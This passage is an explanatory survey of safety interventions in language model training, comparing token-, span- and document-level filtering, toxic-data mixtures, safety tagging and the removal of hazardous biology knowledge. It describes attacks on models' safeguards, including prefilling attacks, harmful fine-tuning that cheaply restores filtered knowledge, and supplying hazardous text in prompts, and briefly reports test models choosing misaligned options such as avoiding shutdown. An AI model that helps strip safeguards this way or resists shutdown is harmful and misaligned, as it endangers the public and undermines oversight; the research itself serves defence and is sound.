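# Choosing the Right Granularity for Safety Interventions in Language Model Training

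## The units at which training can be changed

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, a long first phase of training on a large share of the public web. Shorter phases of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then shape how it answers. Developers who want a model to lack certain dangerous knowledge or avoid certain behaviour can intervene in any of these phases. Whatever method they use, they must also choose its granularity, the size of the unit that the intervention labels and acts on.

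A web page on gardening might contain two sentences on making a poison from a common plant. The developer can drop the two sentences, the page or the whole site. Dropping the site requires almost no reading, but it also removes every harmless page. Dropping the page removes less, but still loses its advice on pruning. Dropping only the two sentences keeps nearly everything, but it requires a tool that can find them among billions of others, with much less text on which to base each judgement.

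The same choice arises outside data filtering. A developer erasing knowledge from a finished model must decide how much of each passage to erase, and one rewarding good answers must decide whether each reward applies to the whole answer or to a single step.

### Tokens, spans, documents and datasets

A token is a word or word fragment, and a language model reads and predicts text one token at a time. Common words usually form a single token, and rare words break into several. OpenAI's GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

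A span is a run of neighbouring tokens, such as a phrase, a sentence or a step of reasoning. Single keywords make poor targets because the content a developer worries about usually lies in a combination of words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) aimed to keep medical knowledge out of small models, and to label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". The meaning of a single word also depends on its context, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computing term.

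A document is a single text in the training data, typically a web page or an article. GPT-2's training set held slightly over 8 million documents in 40 gigabytes of text, an average of about 5 kilobytes, or very roughly a thousand tokens, per document. In fine-tuning data, the equivalent unit is the sample, which consists of a prompt and its response.

A dataset is any collection of documents that the developer treats as a unit, from the pages of a single site to the entire corpus. Decisions at this level often depend on consent or law. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report for the open multilingual model of the same name, describes applying website owners' blocks on AI crawlers retroactively to existing data.

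In practice, developers mix the units. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual and similar material from the corpus and redacted sensitive personal details from all of the pretraining data. Redacting a detail such as a phone number is an intervention on a span.

### A weight on every token

These interventions look like different procedures, but most of them are settings of one formula. Pretraining consists of predicting the next token again and again, and the loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the loss on a text as a plain sum with one term per token. Attaching a weight w to each term gives:

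L(θ) = − Σₜ wₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and p is the probability the model assigns to xₜ given the earlier tokens in the same document. The total loss is the sum over all documents. Ordinary pretraining sets every weight to 1, so a token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the loss, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6. If a token's weight is 0, training no longer adjusts θ to make that token more likely at that position.

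Document filtering gives weight 0 to every token of a flagged document and weight 1 to everything else. Dropping a site gives weight 0 to all its documents, and halving a source's share of the data in effect gives its tokens a smaller weight. Token filtering lets the weights differ within a document. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used both document-level and within-document weights. One comparison model never trained on documents with a safety score of 3 or more, on a scale where higher means more harmful. Another variant received certain documents in full late in pretraining, but the researchers computed the loss only over reflections they had added to those documents.

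The second variant is a case of loss masking, which leaves a token in the model's context but does not train the model to predict it. The alternative, token removal, also keeps the model from reading the token. Rathi and Radford implement removal by replacing each flagged token with a placeholder. Both methods set wₜ to 0 for the flagged token, but removal also changes the context x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ from which the model predicts each later token xₜ in the document.

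If the recipe on the gardening page is loss-masked, the model still processes it when predicting the sentence that follows. That sentence still makes sense, but the model may form a useful internal representation of the recipe because the recipe helps predict later text. Removing the recipe prevents this but leaves a gap in the text. Dropping the whole page avoids both problems, since none of the remaining tokens had the recipe as context.

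Grosse and colleagues had already separated these two roles of a token, for a different purpose. They wanted to know how a model would change if one token were erased from a training text, either as a target or as an input. Erasing a target means zeroing its term in the loss, and erasing an input means, in their formulation, zeroing the vector that represents it to the model. In their example, they traced how a passage stating that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen influenced a 52-billion-parameter model's ability to complete the same statement. The most influential token was "water" as an input and "hydrogen" as a target. Masking the loss on "water" would therefore leave in place most of what the model learned from the passage about completing that statement.

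Before weights of 0 and 1 inside a document became a safety measure, *RHO-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) used them to make training more efficient. Lin and colleagues first trained a reference model on a small, clean collection of text. They then scored each token of a larger corpus by how much worse the model in training predicted it than the reference model did, and kept the loss only on the highest-scoring 60% or 70%. The full text stayed in context. They continued the pretraining of two existing models on mathematical web pages this way. Compared with using the ordinary loss on the same corpus, average accuracy on mathematics tests was 16.5 percentage points higher for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 10.4 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter one. A model can therefore improve when 30% or 40% of its tokens carry no training signal, if the tokens are chosen well. The way Lin and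 colleagues average the loss also matters for safety work. They divide it by the number of tokens kept rather than the length of the text, so each kept token counts for about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as before.

Unlearning and reinforcement learning also fit this formula, with different weights. Unlearning is further training to remove knowledge from a model. Its simplest form reverses the sign of the loss on the unwanted text, which makes those tokens less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a weight based on the reward replaces the fixed one. The reward may cover a whole response or only part of it.

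### Precision and recall

Developers seldom know which units are harmful, so they usually rely on a classifier, a smaller model that assigns labels. Its errors remove some useful text and leave some harmful text in. The first kind of error lowers precision, the share of flagged text that is unwanted, and the second lowers recall, the share of unwanted text that is flagged.

A hypothetical corpus shows how the unit affects both. It has 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Ten are mostly harmful, with 800 harmful tokens each. Thirty are like the gardening page, with 40 harmful tokens each, and the other 60 have none. In total, 9,200 of the 100,000 tokens are harmful.

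| What the developer removes | Tokens removed | Harmful tokens caught | Recall | Precision | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 mostly harmful documents | 10,000 | 8,000 | 87% | 80% | 2,000 |
| All 40 documents with any harmful text | 40,000 | 9,200 | 100% | 23% | 30,800 |
| Tokens flagged by a good token filter | 9,200 | 8,280 | 90% | 90% | 920 |
| Tokens flagged by a token filter with lower recall | 6,133 | 5,520 | 60% | 90% | 613 |

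Dropping the ten worst documents is a reasonable tradeoff. But dropping the other thirty removes 28,800 harmless tokens to catch 1,200 harmful ones, or 24 for each harmful token. A better document classifier would not help, because the table's figures are already for a classifier that labels every document correctly. Rathi and Radford expect token filters to do better because a document filter has to discard a large amount of harmless text to catch short harmful passages.

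The good token filter catches more harmful tokens than dropping the ten documents does, and it loses fewer harmless ones. That is a Pareto improvement, a change that does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. But a filter with 60% recall misses 3,680 harmful tokens, while dropping the ten documents misses 1,200. In this corpus, a token filter needs recall above 87% to catch more than dropping the documents does. If only the weaker filter is available, a developer who cares mainly about removing harmful text would do better to drop whole documents, though one who cares mainly about keeping harmless text might still filter tokens.

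The developer can also combine the two methods. If the developer first removes the ten documents, then runs the token filter on the remaining ninety, and the filter keeps its 90% precision and recall, the two steps together remove 9,080 of the 9,200 harmful tokens and 2,120 harmless ones. Assuming the same precision is generous, because harmful text is rarer in the remaining documents, so even a low false-positive rate would produce many false positives relative to correct detections. *DETER* (2026) includes a filter of this kind in its experiments on making a suppressed capability hard to restore. The filter removes medical spans from documents that a document filter had kept.

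Real filters may also fall short of the invented 90% figure. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters, two word lists and two classifiers, on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. This result does not estimate precision on the web at large, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the annotators agreed on only 85% of their decisions. The pattern of errors is more informative than the rate. One word list flags any sentence that contains a listed sexual term, regardless of topic. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, it flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Recall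 had gaps too, as all four filters passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or as harmful in how they represent people. The filters did badly even though a sentence is already a fairly small unit, so achieving the higher precision that smaller units make possible also requires a labeller that takes account of context.

### Early signs that documents are too coarse

Before anyone had directly compared token and document filters, two observations suggested that models learn from pieces much smaller than a document. The older one comes from GPT-2. Radford and colleagues deliberately removed non-English web pages from its training set. When they then tested the model on translation, with a few example pairs in the prompt, they were surprised to find that it had learned some French. It scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English on BLEU, which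 measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte corpus, one part in 4,000. A search of the text found English articles that contained some French, for instance a politician's remark followed by its translation. A filter had let these articles through because it judged the language of each page as a whole.

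These scores were modest. The score of 5 into French was slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list, and the best system of the time that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5 into English. GPT-2's score into English was higher largely because it already wrote English well. The researchers did not train a second model without the French fragments, so the fragments' role was plausible but untested.

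In a later controlled experiment on a related question, *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on equal amounts of English and French, with and without the 2.4% of the corpus that mixed the two languages within a document. Without the mixed documents, translation into French fell from 25.4 to 12.1 BLEU, even though the model was still trained on billions of words of French. The score rose to 22.7 when the researchers put back only documents that contained the same text in both languages (15% of what they had removed), and to 17.4 when they put back only documents that switched between languages without translating (73%).

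A small share of the data can thus account for much of a capability, and a share's size is a poor indicator of how much it contributes. GPT-2's fragments fall between the two types because they were short quotations that often came with a translation. But Shao and colleagues added and removed whole documents, so their result does not show whether removing only the French passages would have had the same effect.

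The second observation comes from the work of Grosse and colleagues on influence functions. An influence function estimates how a model's parameters, and through them the probability of a particular answer, would change if training included one more copy of a given text. Retraining a large model for every text would cost far too much, so the method works from gradients, which record the direction in which each text pushes the parameters:

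influence ≈ qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ r, with r = Σₜ rₜ

The vector r is the gradient of the loss on the training text, and q is the gradient of the loss on the answer in question. The matrix between them corrects for how sensitive the model's outputs are to each direction of change, with λ as a small stabilising constant. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, r is also a sum over tokens, so the influence of a text splits into a contribution from each token.

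When the researchers coloured training texts by these contributions, the colours were very uneven, and in some texts most of the effect came from a single phrase or sentence. In one influential passage for a question about the first US president, the highlights fell around the name George Washington, and the rest mattered little.

Grosse and colleagues warn against reading such maps too literally. The contribution at one position draws on the whole text, since the model's internal state there reflects earlier tokens and the gradient reflects later ones. The highlighted token is also the one just before the token the model is learning to predict. The researchers could make little sense of why some contributions were positive and others negative. The maps are good for finding the part of a text that matters, but they do not measure the effect of deleting a given word.

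Later work measured the unevenness. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents it had learned each fact from, and tested whether gradient-based scores could find those documents. In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and many distracting documents, a simple method that scored every token recovered 1% of the right documents. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%.

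The rest of the gain came from changing the loss used to compute the scores. The gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks towards zero on a token that the model already predicts with confidence, even if that token states the fact in question. The method recovered all of the right documents when it used a loss without this property and counted only the top ten tokens, which kept hundreds of irrelevant tokens from diluting the evidence. Across several methods and settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

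A similar dilution appears in reinforcement learning. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) found that whole-response gradients did not show which responses had taught a model a certain behaviour. The gradient at the token that triggers the behaviour did point in the expected direction in all three training runs, but the alignment was weak (0.11 to 0.30, where 1 means identical directions), and the study tested only one trigger token.

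None of this proves that a developer should act on the smallest unit that contains the evidence. A model may also learn from the tokens around a harmful passage, as one result in *DETER* suggests. *DETER* adds a term to the pretraining loss that makes a chosen subject, here medicine, harder to learn through later fine-tuning. With general performance held equal, applying the term only to medical tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than applying it to entire medical documents. However, it also left the medical knowledge easier to restore.

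## Changing the share of toxic text in a whole corpus

The coarsest decision about a training set is how much of each kind of text to include. Most of the evidence at this level concerns toxic text: insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people. Developers have usually filtered it out because they expect a model trained on less abuse to produce less. The opposing argument is that a model has to be able to recognize toxic text in order to avoid it. On this view, removing all of it makes the model harder to correct with later safety training.

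### The cost of heavier filtering

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, a corpus of web pages. They used an automatic classifier, the Perspective API, to score each document's toxicity from 0 to 1, then dropped every document above a cutoff. The five cutoffs kept between 61% and 98% of the data. They also tried an inverse filter, which dropped the least toxic documents and kept 92%.

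The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on that task. The inverse filter gave the best recognition on every test set. Question answering performance on unrelated subjects also fell, by 2.7% on average at the strictest cutoff. Longpre and colleagues point out that the smaller amount of data may explain that loss, but it cannot explain why the inverse filter raised the same average by 1.7%, since the model trained with that filter also had less data than the unfiltered one.

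Some of the drawbacks come from filtering by document. Highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for text quality than documents with little toxicity. Books in the Pile, a second corpus in the study, were an extreme case because their well-edited prose also contained strong language and erotic scenes.

### Toxic text and later correction

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, so in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured toxicity before and after trying to correct it. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the corpus from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

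They then tried four corrections: a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and activation steering. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Activation steering shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' continuations on two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

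| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

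Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained on clean data. After every correction it was the less toxic of the two, though only by about two points with supervised fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 4chan share of 10% and rose at higher shares, but stayed below that of the model trained on clean data. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment and do not offer 10% as a general rule.

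Their explanation is geometric. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activation space, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. Writing vᵢ for the direction of concept i, as a vector of length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Steering subtracts some amount α of the toxicity direction from the model's activations. This also moves them along every other concept's direction, by α times that direction's overlap with the toxicity direction. If the overlap is 0.8, the activations move four-fifths as far along an unrelated concept's direction as along the toxicity direction, so a developer can steer only slightly before the model's other abilities suffer. The hypothesis is that a concept that is rare in the training data has to share its direction with more common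 ones, while a frequent concept has a more distinct direction.

In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature fell towards the average for the other features as its data increased. For the real models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 points for the difference. The average gain is small, but the number of highly accurate heads also grew, and steering acts only on the 30 chosen heads.

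The side effects of steering only partly fit this explanation. Weak steering raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.03 in both models, and removed 33 points of ToxiGen toxicity from the 10% model, compared with only 5 from the clean one. But strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10% model and 0.28 in the clean one, and a model with a cleaner toxicity direction should not have the larger increase. The evidence is therefore stronger for the finding that the 10% model is easier to correct than for this explanation of it.

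### Safety Pretraining, step by step

Developers who think a model needs to know about toxic text don't have to train it on the original wording. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of the information in unsafe web pages but changed how the pages presented it. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models in four steps.

The researchers first scored the text with two models. One was a small classifier, trained on labels from a GPT-4-class model, that rates text from 0 (safe) to 5. The other was a larger language model. They kept the higher of the two scores, which favours recall over precision. The small classifier reads long texts in chunks and reports the highest chunk score, so one bad passage can give a whole document a high score.

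In the second step, a language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as lectures and podcasts, adding context about the harm involved. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows. In the third step, a model turned the worst documents, those with scores of 4 and 5, into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. It then turned the dialogues into educational articles on the moral questions they raised.

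The last step inserted a special tag at random positions in unsafe text, with the tags amounting to 5% of the text's length. When the model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and, at every step, discards the half after which the model assigns the tag the highest probability.

To measure each step's contribution, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless math problems, a process that often weakens the effects of safety training, and then sent them harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that a model complies with.

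| Pretraining data | Unit of the added step | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | None | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | Document | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | Document | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | Document | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | Document | 20.0% |
| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | Token positions within flagged text | About 8% |

Training only on the safest documents made the model five points worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having been trained on unsafe patterns. In their figures, rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1, although they describe moral education as bringing the largest gain. These reductions depend on the order in which the researchers added the steps, and the last step changed how the model generates text as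 well as its training data. Tagging only the fine-tuning data left the rate at about 30%, so the tags had to be present during pretraining.

The 20.0% result weakens the strong form of the argument for toxic data. It came from a model trained on rewritten pages and lessons about harm, which was much safer than the model trained on the raw pages. The safer model seems to have needed information about toxic material more than the material itself.

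*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting a corpus substantially reduced model toxicity, but that strong rewriting could weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity and make the text more formulaic.

Several members of the same team later varied when these measures begin. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced them after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run, or never, and trained only on safe data until then. With ordinary text generation, the model that never received the measures was the least safe after pretraining, and those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. Starting at 0% was best for SafeBeam, which depends on a reliable association between the tag and unsafe text. Models that started later saw less safety material, so the total amount alone cannot explain these results.

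### A verdict after every passage

A tag at a random position may come before the content it is meant to mark. Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method in *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), places the signal more precisely. It keeps every document in the corpus but divides it into segments of whole sentences, for example up to 100 words long. A small safety classifier labels each segment "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category of harm, and the label goes into the text directly after the segment. An unsafe label is followed by the end-of-text token, which trains the model to stop there.

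The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and then fine-tuned them on responses with the same kind of verdicts. One test was a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first few characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The model complied in 64.2% of cases when trained without reflections and in 7.5% when both phases included them. Reflections in pretraining alone did not lower the rate (65.5%). Reflections in fine-tuning alone lowered it to 17.7%, so most of the protection came from the fine-tuning data, though adding reflections to pretraining strengthened it.

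Li, Tang and colleagues also varied the maximum segment length, using smaller models with 360 million parameters. Compliance under the prefilling attack was 21.2% with a maximum of 100 words, 27.0% with 200, 39.4% with 300 and 33.0% with 1,000. The shortest segments worked best, but compliance did not rise steadily with length. Shorter segments also mean more verdicts per document, so the gain may come from training on more verdicts as much as from more precise labels.

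The protection depends on who controls the model. Training on harmful examples raised compliance to 79.5%, but to only 7.0% when the provider mixed a few of its own samples into the customer's fine-tuning data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a reflection. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can fine-tune it without these two measures.

### Which text produces the effect

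Experiments that vary the proportion of toxic text compare whole mixtures, so they don't show which difference between the mixtures matters. Posts on 4chan differ from C4 pages in style and subject as well as in toxicity. Comparing these models with one trained on a mixture containing 10% polite forum posts would show how much of the improvement comes from toxicity itself.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) uses a similar control for removing individual sentences. Dropping all the toxic sentences from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total, significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed their performance. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. Rewriting the toxic sentences instead reduced bias surprisingly little. The paper measured the models throughout pretraining, before any later correction, so its results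 agree with the first row of the 4chan results, where the model trained on cleaner data was less toxic.

Removing text can also improve a model's behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of text about AI systems on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The test questions offered an AI assistant a safe action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. Filtering out most documents about AI lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Keeping those documents and adding invented stories of AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. Many of the stories describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it. The researchers wrote the stories around the test questions, but the share of misaligned choices also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions with no matching stories.

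They also trained a model with extra stories of AI systems behaving badly. It made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model at first (51%), but fewer after both went through the same safety training. This resembles the 4chan result, but in a larger model and for a different behaviour.

Models can also learn to give harmful answers from harmless documents. Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs, in which the only forbidden answers name a drug that causes a given harm. They removed every text that stated such an answer, but kept the texts that list side effects and those that name drugs with good effects. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the models still gave 43.2% of the forbidden answers, apparently by reversing the side-effect statements. A classifier that looks for forbidden answers would have passed all the documents that made this possible.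 Removing every mention of a harmful outcome almost eliminated the forbidden answers, but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Toxicity is also a special case, because a developer wants the model to recognise abuse and decline to produce it. Developers usually want a model not to know the instructions for a weapon, and may accept that it recognises them poorly as a result. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model trained without medical knowledge can still learn to refuse medical questions.

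*IF-GUIDE* (2025) used influence functions to trace toxic output back to the training data. Standard influence functions failed to identify the harmful records, but a version that scores individual tokens succeeded. Suppressing the effect of the tokens it identified during training reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with no intervention.

The 4chan posts could have affected the model as context or as text it was trained to predict, and even a perfect list of toxic tokens would not show which. Processing the posts as context might be enough to improve the model's internal representation of toxicity, while its higher toxicity before correction presumably comes from learning to generate toxic text. Masking the loss on toxic sentences separates these effects, because the sentences remain in the context but the model isn't trained to predict them.

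## Removing whole documents about dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering training data has worked poorly against toxicity because a model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact. They suggest it may still work for dangerous science, where the knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. For example, a model that never learned how to alter a virus cannot explain how from memory. They also attacked the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained. The version trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

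Their main concern was open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. A developer cannot recall such a model after release, and users can remove any safeguard outside the model.

### A word list and a classifier

The researchers filtered for proxy knowledge rather than weapon recipes. Proxy knowledge means facts about pathogens and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless themselves but close to what an attacker would need. Their examples came from WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Its makers also supply 24,453 biology papers with such content and 66,360 on general biology.

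The filter's first stage is a list of 6,178 terms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and classified each by whether it was relevant to biological risk. Any document with fewer than two of the listed terms stays in the corpus without further checks. The second stage is a classifier that reads the flagged documents in chunks. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the filter removes the whole document. O'Brien and colleagues set that threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a flagged document stays only if the classifier scores every chunk as almost certainly harmless.

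On a test set of papers and web pages, the word list had a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%. Used alone, it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues give no precision or recall for the classifier.

The word list's precision on ordinary web pages was probably far below 44%, because hazardous documents made up more than a third of the test set. The classifier's training data gives a better estimate. Llama labeled about 75,000 web pages that the word list had flagged, and marked about 8,500 of them, or 11%, as containing proxy knowledge. The classifier, which was trained partly on those labels, produced a similar proportion. With its threshold at 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the word list flagged. If these labels are roughly right, the word list alone discarded about eight harmless documents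 for every hazardous one.

Even the two-stage filter removed some unexpected documents, including a news story about Covid and oil prices, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture in which academic text made up about 30%. Their strong filter used the word list alone in both phases. Their weak filter added the classifier in the second phase, which cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. They trained all models on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models' training data repeated some text. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute, with both stages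 in both phases, added less than 1% to the total compute.

WMDP's biology questions offer four answers, so guessing scores 25%. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge. Three other models had all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly after seeing only the answer options, so the researchers dropped those 405. In a second test, they showed the model no options and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. The last column of the table averages four general tests, including the broad knowledge test MMLU.

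| Training data | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, no options shown | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When questions came without answer options to compare, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They stayed clearly above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because good guesswork can still answer some of those questions. Their general knowledge hardly declined. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point rise on one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model overall.

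### Anthropic's filter and the 33% figure

In the same month, Anthropic tested a document filter on its own pretraining data, targeting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The researchers gave every document a harmfulness score, removed those above a threshold, and drew on a larger pool of text to keep the filtered and unfiltered training sets equal in size. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge.

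They describe this as a 33% relative reduction, which counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing gives:

- without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- with the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- relative reduction: 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.33

Subtracting chance is reasonable, since a model with no relevant knowledge would still score 25%. But the resulting percentage is sensitive to small errors because accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. Each score is uncertain by 0.4 points, and shifting both by that much in opposite directions gives a reduction of 25% to 41%. By the same formula, the multiple-choice scores in *Deep Ignorance* fell by 42% with the strong filter and 50% with the weak one. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and different selections of questions.

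Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test results can be a poor guide to its value as a filter. Their most accurate classifier, a large model prompted with a written definition of harmful content, scored 0.96 on F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall), against 0.94 for a small fine-tuned model. The large model took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check after the small one. A language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents in their classifier test differed too much from real pretraining text.

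### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

Chen and colleagues left open whether further training could restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on WMDP's hazardous papers, which include sources for some of the test questions. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted for up to the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged.

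Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack run would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect obtaining the data to be harder, since WMDP's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and dangerous material might be even harder to compile. It is unknown how much of this material an attacker would need.

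Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. Most of the relevant sequences are public and easy to find. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins or their close relatives. The models became worse at predicting viral sequences but stayed about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

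### Dangerous information in the prompt

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, then asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still understand the text, presumably because they knew enough general biology. A model that can search the web could therefore find the missing information and use it.

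How much a model helps an attacker by looking up the removed material is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the source directly, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker when the source is hard to understand and the model can explain it.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at answering questions from the abstract, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract. For open-weight models, the remaining safeguards are controls on access to the models or to dangerous data. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also screen requests and answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could even benefit from a filtered model's ability to use information it is given, by connecting the model to a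 database of sensitive information that only trusted users can access.

### Training against the removed documents

A filter normally discards the documents it flags, but a developer could also use them to weaken the model's knowledge further. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the hazardous papers with false details and added them to the second training phase. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often increased the models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

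In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi used the removed documents more directly, with medicine standing in for dangerous knowledge. They pretrained on a filtered corpus, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇L(kept documents)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη ∇L(medical documents)

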